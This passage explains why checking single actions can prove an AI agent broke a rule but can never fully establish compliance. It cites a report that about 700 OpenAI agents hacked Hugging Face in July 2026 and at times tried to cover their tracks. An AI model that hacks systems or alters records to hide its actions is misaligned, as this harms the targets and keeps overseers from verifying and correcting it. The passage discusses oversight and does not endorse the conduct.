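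One bad action is enough to prove a violation of a rule like "never resist shutdown", but no number of good actions can fully establish compliance. Checking single actions is well suited to enforcing such rules if the records are accurate, but agents may tamper with them. BNN Bloomberg reports that in July 2026 a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Even with a ban on hiding records, somebody would have needed records that the agents couldn't alter to check whether they complied.

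Single actions can also reveal that people approved the wrong rule. Suppose a hospital's AI is copying patient files to a backup overnight, reaches its agreed stopping point with a tenth of the files left, and waits until morning for someone to renew its permission. During the night the main system fails. The AI has followed Microsoft's code exactly and would pass a compliance test. The hospital's managers might still decide that they had put the stopping point in the wrong place, which they could hardly have learned by rereading the rule.
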